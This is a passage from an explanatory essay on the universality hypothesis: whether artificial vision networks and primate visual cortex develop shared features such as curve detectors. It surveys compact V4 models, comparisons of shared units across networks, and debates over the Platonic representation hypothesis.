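Progress is slower in larger brains. *Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system*, a 2024 study of the fly, says that mapping such circuits directly in mammals has so far been highly challenging or even impossible, and calls the reconstructed pieces "tiny slivers" of visual systems. For V4, the closest evidence is the tracing from V1 to V2 by Hassanpour and colleagues, which covers an earlier stage and follows groups of cells rather than individual ones.

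A block of V4 the size of the MICrONS volume could hold an entire curvature domain, which is about half a millimetre wide. It would show how curve cells connect with one another and which inhibitory cells contact them. But the V1 and V2 cells that supply pieces of contour would lie outside the block, so only the cut ends of their axons would be in it. To test the tangent algorithm, researchers would also need to record from those cells and trace their axons into the block.

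### A circuit read from a model of V4

Another approach is to make a model of a V4 cell small enough to understand. Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, reduced a model with 60 million parameters to models about 5,000 times smaller, one for each cell. A 2023 preprint, *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, describes the method:

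1. They recorded from V4 in three monkeys and used 44 sessions, with about 78,000 different images in total, to train the large model. It takes features from ResNet50, a network trained to classify objects, and passes them through a set of further networks.
2. They used the large model to predict each cell's responses to 12 million photographs, and trained a small five-layer network to imitate the predictions.
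3. They removed units that contributed little, stopping when accuracy had fallen by 5%.

The compact models had a median of 164 units. They explained 55% of the explainable variance in a typical cell, compared with 60% for the large model and 45% for a weighted sum of ResNet50's units. In tests on real cells, images that maximised a compact model's output drove the cell it modelled about 2.5 times as strongly as ordinary photographs did. Slight changes to a photograph shifted the cells' responses in the direction the models predicted, raising them by 84% on average or lowering them by 33%.

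Most of the compact models had many units in their first three layers and far fewer after that. The first three layers were also similar from one cell's model to the next. Cowley and colleagues therefore looked for the source of a cell's selectivity at the point where the model narrows. They examined one model that responded to small dots and found six especially important units in its third layer. Four detect the curved edges at a dot's four "corners" and excite the next layer. The other two respond to long edges and inhibit the next layer.

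The preference for small dots arises because the four signals overlap for a small dot but fall in separate places for a large one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each signal adds 1 and the next unit subtracts a threshold of 2. A small dot gives 4 − 2 = 2. A large dot gives 1 − 2 = −1 at each of four places, which rectification turns into 0, and its long edges add inhibition. A very tiny dot excites the four units too weakly.

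Cowley and colleagues confirmed this reading by removing units from the model. The model stopped distinguishing dot sizes when they removed one fourth-layer unit, but its preference hardly changed when they removed about 40 of the 54 units in the third layer.

The recipe resembles the curve circuit in InceptionV1, since pieces of contour in the right places excite the detector and the wrong contours inhibit it. There are three reasons why it is still a hypothesis about the brain:

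- The researchers fitted the model to responses, and different circuits can produce the same responses. Signals in the model pass only from earlier layers to later ones. If V4 cells detect dots by exchanging signals with one another, the fit would still yield a one-way recipe.
- The large model starts from ResNet50's features. A small network trained directly on the recordings explained only 11% of the variance, so the method depends on the large model's predictions. Some of the resemblance to artificial circuits may therefore come from an artificial network.
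- Nearly half of the explainable variance remains unexplained, and could depend on steps that the model lacks.

Cowley and colleagues call the result a "testable circuit hypothesis". Mitya Chklovskii, a neuroscientist who did not take part in the study, expressed a similar reservation in KIOS's *Scientists make a pocket-sized AI brain with help from monkey neurons* (2026), saying that the model could help explain human brains if it really replicates strategies found in nature.

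The hypothesis predicts that a dot-selective V4 cell receives excitation from cells tuned to small curved edges and inhibition, perhaps indirectly, from cells tuned to long ones. Cowley and colleagues propose testing this by tracing and disrupting the cells' inputs. A compact model of a curve-selective cell would be especially useful, because researchers could compare it step by step with the known circuit in InceptionV1. For a fair comparison, the large model it is derived from should learn from recordings alone. Otherwise, any tangent algorithm it contains could have come from a network trained to classify photographs.

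## What does the answer mean for the universality hypothesis?

The universality hypothesis is primarily a claim about artificial networks. It is easier to test in them than in brains because researchers can train many networks and record every unit. If two networks trained on the same photographs don't develop the same features, there is little reason to expect a network and a monkey to do so.

### Do artificial networks share features with one another?

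When Olah and colleagues proposed the hypothesis in 2020, they showed curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four networks: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They had also seen a couple of low-level features recur in networks trained to recognise places, and in plain convolutional networks trained from scratch. They could not say whether such features were typical. All these networks are convolutional. The researchers also looked for features they already knew, so they could not determine from this comparison how many other features lack a counterpart.

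Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four copies of a network based on AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired every unit in one copy with the unit whose activity correlated best with its own in the same layer of another copy. In each convolutional layer, the correlations ranged from nearly 1 for the best pairs to about 0.3 for the worst. On average, matches were closest in the first layer and poorest in the fourth.

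Even with the same design, photographs and task, some units in one copy of a network have an almost perfect counterpart in another copy, and others have none. Li and colleagues conclude that the copies share a core of features, while rarer ones form in only some copies. A unit without a counterpart may still carry a feature that the other copy spreads over several units. Li and colleagues found signs of this, since small groups of units often carried the same information in two copies even though the individual units differed.

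Networks with different designs and tasks also have units in common. *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid et al., 2023) compared eight vision models, five that analyse images and three that generate them. Some had learned from category labels, some from captions and some from images alone. The study kept a pair of units only if each was among the other's five best matches. A typical search found about 50 shared concepts, including contours, shading, colours and parts of objects. This count is incomplete because each search used images from one generator, sometimes of a single category such as a dog breed.

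Larger networks have more shared units, but these make up a smaller part of the whole. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, matched units between vision transformers that had from about 40,000 to 600,000 units each. The number of matched units R grew with the number of units N as

R = c · N^α

with α between about 0.5 and 0.7. If α is 0.6, a network 15 times larger has about five times as many matched units, so their share falls to roughly a third of what it was. Untrained networks produced few matches and no such trend. The rule for accepting a pair set no minimum correlation, however, so some pairs may be the best available and still respond rather differently.

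Dravid and colleagues attribute the trend to competition between features for units. The most useful features each get their own unit, which makes them easy to match, while the network mixes the rest in ways that differ from one training run to the next. If the usefulness of the r-th feature falls as r^(−β), with β above 1, the number of features with their own unit grows as N^(1/β). An α of 0.6 corresponds to a β of about 1.7. If this explanation is right, matched units should respond more purely to one feature as networks grow. This pattern appeared when a language model judged the images that excited each unit.

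In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one sparse autoencoder on three vision transformers together, to find features that a network spreads over several units. The autoencoder learned to turn the activity of any one model into a short list of active features, then reconstruct the activity of all three from that list. The features it found in every model included curves, although DINOv2 responded more strongly to large curves than the other two did.

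More than 1,000 of the 6,144 features were active about equally often in the three models. A feature could be active equally often in each model but never on the same image patch, so the researchers also counted how often it was active in all three at once. For the hundred or so most important features, this was between 50% and 80% of the time, and the proportion was lower for less important features. A few features appeared in only one model. For example, only DINOv2 had features for lines converging towards a vanishing point, perhaps because its training rewards consistency between different views of an image.

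The method favours shared features, because a feature that helps reconstruct the activations of three models reduces the error more than a feature that helps with only one. When Thasarathan and colleagues trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on each model separately, each one contained close counterparts of only 23% to 38% of the universal features. Some of the rest may be real features that separate training misses, and others may be products of the joint training.

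### The Platonic representation hypothesis

A bolder claim is that networks are becoming more alike as they improve. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that models of images and models of text are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal forms. Their main measure takes n images with captions and asks whether a vision model and a language model agree on which items are similar:

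S = (1/n) · Σᵢ |Aₖ(i) ∩ Bₖ(i)| / k

Aₖ(i) is the set of the k items closest to item i in one model, and Bₖ(i) is the corresponding set in the other. If the models share four of each item's ten nearest neighbours, S is 0.4. Huh and colleagues found that more capable language models matched vision models more closely.

Several critics have since narrowed the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that many similarity scores rise with a network's size even when two networks have nothing in common. Wide layers produce more chance similarity, and deep networks offer more pairs of layers from which to report the best. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times, repeated the whole procedure, and took a high score τ from the shuffled data as the new zero:

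S_corrected = max(0, (S − τ) / (1 − τ))

A raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.14 if τ is 0.30. For a global score that compares the similarities among all items, the correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. For a score based on shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are neighbours and that global convergence largely disappears, although a correlation of 0.45 means that a weaker trend remains.

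*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replies that this comparison changes two things at once. The neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, whereas the other scores are global and depend on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that also ignores exact distances. For each model, it finds the shortest set of links that joins all the items together, then counts the links that two models have in common. Agreement on this measure also survived the correction and generally rose with capability, but it weakened when the shared links had to have similar lengths. The result is also evidence against the view in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) that performance and similarity are related only under the neighbour measure.

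Comparing nearest neighbours may be a coarse test of agreement. Huh and colleagues used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, about 1% of the collection, and two models may agree in so small a collection because it contains nothing closer. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million items, and the agreement between a vision model and a language model on ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored 0.35 to 0.62 in collections of a million items or more. This is better news for shared visual features than the drop alone suggests, because the fine-grained disagreement is between vision and language.

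Even perfect agreement on neighbours would not establish shared features, as the earlier example of units that mix curves with redness shows. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical version of this problem. If something in a model is active for dogs and sometimes for foxes, it might represent "dog", with occasional errors, or "dog or fox". We can't tell which from correlations between two models, because both may respond to the same foxes. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts a narrower claim of alignment, but objects that Huh and colleagues never identify a representation on which models could converge, since the probabilities of events in the world are not themselves a representation.

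*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) notes that Huh and colleagues mention brains only briefly, as extra support for their original argument. It turns their idea into a prediction that, if brains share the ideal representation, larger and more capable models should match them better. In vision the prediction holds only up to a point, since Linsley and colleagues found a worse match with monkey IT among the most accurate networks.

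### Why might networks and brains converge?

A brain differs from a network in more ways than two networks differ from each other. Most of the networks compared here learned by backpropagation, many from the same photographs, and their engineers borrow designs from one another. A monkey learns from moving scenes without labels, with a visual system shaped by evolution. If monkeys and networks both develop a family of curve detectors, the cause can't be a quirk of ImageNet or of one training method. Chen and Bonner's finding that the dimensions networks share with each other are also the ones they share with human cortex supports this conclusion. Several quite different causes could still explain the similarity.

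One possible explanation is the statistics of natural images. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field had a program learn to describe patches of natural photographs with as few active elements as possible, an approach called sparse coding. The elements became small oriented filters, much like the receptive fields of simple cells. The same principle could produce curve detectors. In 2001 Mariano Sigman and colleagues reported that edges in natural scenes tend to lie on a common circle. A system that uses as few active elements as possible would then benefit from having one element for an arc instead of several for its pieces. On this account, almost any system that learns efficiently from natural images will develop curve detectors.

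Shared architecture could also explain the similarity, since engineers modelled convolutional networks partly on the cortex. Architecture can raise similarity scores even without training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights scored 0.864 on a common global measure, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Work by Gröger and colleagues suggests that layer width could account for part of such a score. In vision, Dravid and colleagues found very few matched units in untrained networks, so architecture explains the similarity of whole layers more easily than it explains matching features. Convolution isn't necessary for curve features, since a vision transformer also has them, but a transformer still has successive stages and cuts the image into local patches.

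Perhaps the task matters more, because anything that has to recognise objects needs their outlines, and outlines contain curves. The models in *Rosetta Neurons* shared contour units although some had learned to name objects and others to generate images, so learning to name objects can't be essential. It is harder to exclude the broader explanation that both tasks require outlines, since generating a convincing image of a dog also requires getting its outline right.

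Early visual features may be less specific than they look. Pandey, Pachitariu and colleagues (2022), in *Structured random receptive fields enable informative sensory encodings*, modelled each V1 cell's receptive field as a random draw of weights,

w ~ N(0, C)

where N is a normal distribution with a mean of zero. The matrix C sets how the weights at different points of the image vary together, so that neighbouring weights are alike and large weights stay within a small region. The model described receptive fields from mice and monkeys well. Artificial networks with fixed weights drawn in this way, in which only the final stage learned, also needed fewer training examples than networks with unstructured random weights. A brain and a network might therefore resemble each other early on merely because both contain a varied supply of local filters. This is much less plausible for curves. Independent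 random draws would not produce InceptionV1's rotated copies of one circuit, and no unit in the untrained AlexNet fitted the V4 curvature model as well as the best cells did.

Some of the similarity between brains and networks could also come from researchers' choices, because physiologists often selected cells and images with shape in mind. But curves also appear, among other patterns, in the images that computers optimised for V4 cells, so the experimenters did not invent curve selectivity. It may still be less common in the cortex than published studies make it seem.

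These causes can act together, so the practical question is how much each contributes. The experiments below would help to separate them.

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Image statistics | Train a network on images in which curves are common but useless for the task | A curve family forms anyway |
| Task | Train it on images in which curves are rare but the task depends on them | A curve family forms anyway |
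| Architecture | Train a network without local receptive fields or patches on natural photographs | No curve family forms, even if the network performs well |
| Generic filters | Compare a trained network with an untrained one whose filters have similar sizes and smoothness | Both match V4 curve cells equally well |
| Choice of stimuli | Sample units and cells at random and test them with images chosen without regard to shape | Curves explain their responses no better than arbitrary shapes do |

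All but the last of these experiments manipulate or compare networks, which is easy to do. The closest equivalent of the first two in an animal would be to control what it sees from birth, but its visual system would still have whatever evolution built into it.

### How much should curve detectors change anyone's mind?

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh a match. Let U be the claim that brains and networks usually form the same features from natural images, and E a new finding. Then

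odds of U after E = odds of U before E × P(E if U is true) / P(E if U is false)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. A finding strongly supports U only when it would be unlikely if U were false. The next table starts from even odds and uses invented probabilities.

| Finding | P if U is true | P if U is false | Ratio | Probability of U afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brains and networks both have curve detectors | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 54% |
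| Partial match with a loosely specified prediction | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2 | 67% |
| Exact match with a precise, surprising prediction | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 | 89% |

Finding curve detectors in both systems barely changes the odds of U. Both systems have edge detectors and contours in the world bend, so curve detectors were likely whether or not U is true. A thorough search that found none in one of the two systems would have been far more informative. With the same numbers, it would have cut the probability of U to 20%.

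The surprising prediction is less likely to succeed than the curve comparison even if U is true, but its success would be very hard to explain if U were false. This is why Olah and colleagues hope that a network could reveal a feature unknown to biology. The mouse cells that resemble high-low frequency detectors seem closer to the middle row, because the prediction was loose and the match is only partial. A reader who puts the probability of such a match at 0.4 if U is false gets a ratio of only 1.25, so the result depends heavily on how easily the cells could have counted as a match.

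Naming a candidate in advance matters for the same reason. Suppose researchers searched the cortex for 20 unfamiliar network features, with a 5% chance of finding each one if U is false. The chance of finding at least one would then be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Even if U made finding at least one certain, the ratio would be about 1.6 instead of 8. Olah and colleagues avoided this problem by naming only one candidate.

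### What each version implies for research on AI systems

"Universality" can mean several things, and the differences affect how much of the work on one AI system carries over to the next.

In the strong version, nearly all important features and circuits recur. Researchers could then compile what Olah and colleagues call a "periodic table of visual features" and explain a new model largely by finding known entries in it. A close match with brains would make the table more useful, because researchers could draw on decades of physiology for entries to look for.

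The evidence from artificial networks best fits a partial version of the universality hypothesis, in which some features recur and others have to be worked out afresh in each model. Edges, colours, curves and many object parts recur, while some units have no close match even in a separately trained copy of the same network. The evidence for shared circuits is weaker than for shared features, because nearly all of these comparisons match responses rather than weights.

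As networks grow, a partial catalogue gains entries but covers a smaller share of the units. Suppose it covers 30% of the units in a network of 40,000. Under Dravid and colleagues' trend with α = 0.6, the catalogue for a network of 600,000 units would have five times as many entries but cover only about 10% of the units. The entries may still matter out of proportion to their number. Thasarathan and colleagues found that features that were more often active in all three models at once also tended to contribute more to reconstructing the models' activity, with a correlation of 0.63. Part of that correlation is automatic, because features that are active more often tend to score higher on both measures.

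Researchers could also use shared units to decide where to begin in an unfamiliar model. Dravid and colleagues tried this with language models, using a single unit that two models had in common to pick out JavaScript programs from a collection in several languages. The unit scored 0.98 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, while a JavaScript-responsive unit without a match in the other model scored 0.09. This compares only one unit of each kind, but it suggests that looking for matches is an easy way to find units with a clear meaning.

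In the weak version, only the simplest features, such as edge filters, recur, so researchers must start almost from scratch with each new model. Olah and colleagues think that research on circuits could continue even then. They compare the situation to a biology in which every species had cells with entirely different components, so scientists would have to study a few important species instead of cells in general. Researchers would likewise study a few models that matter to society and hope that those models stop changing every year. Unlike universality, the essay's claims about features and circuits have to be true for such research to have anything to describe in any model.

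Researchers could use the same methods even on networks that don't share features, because the tests that Cammarata and colleagues applied to curve detectors would also work on a feature that exists in only one network. But they would lose the labour saved by reusing findings across networks. *Curve Detectors* and *Curve Circuits* took years of work on a few units, and under weak universality most of their findings would apply only to InceptionV1.
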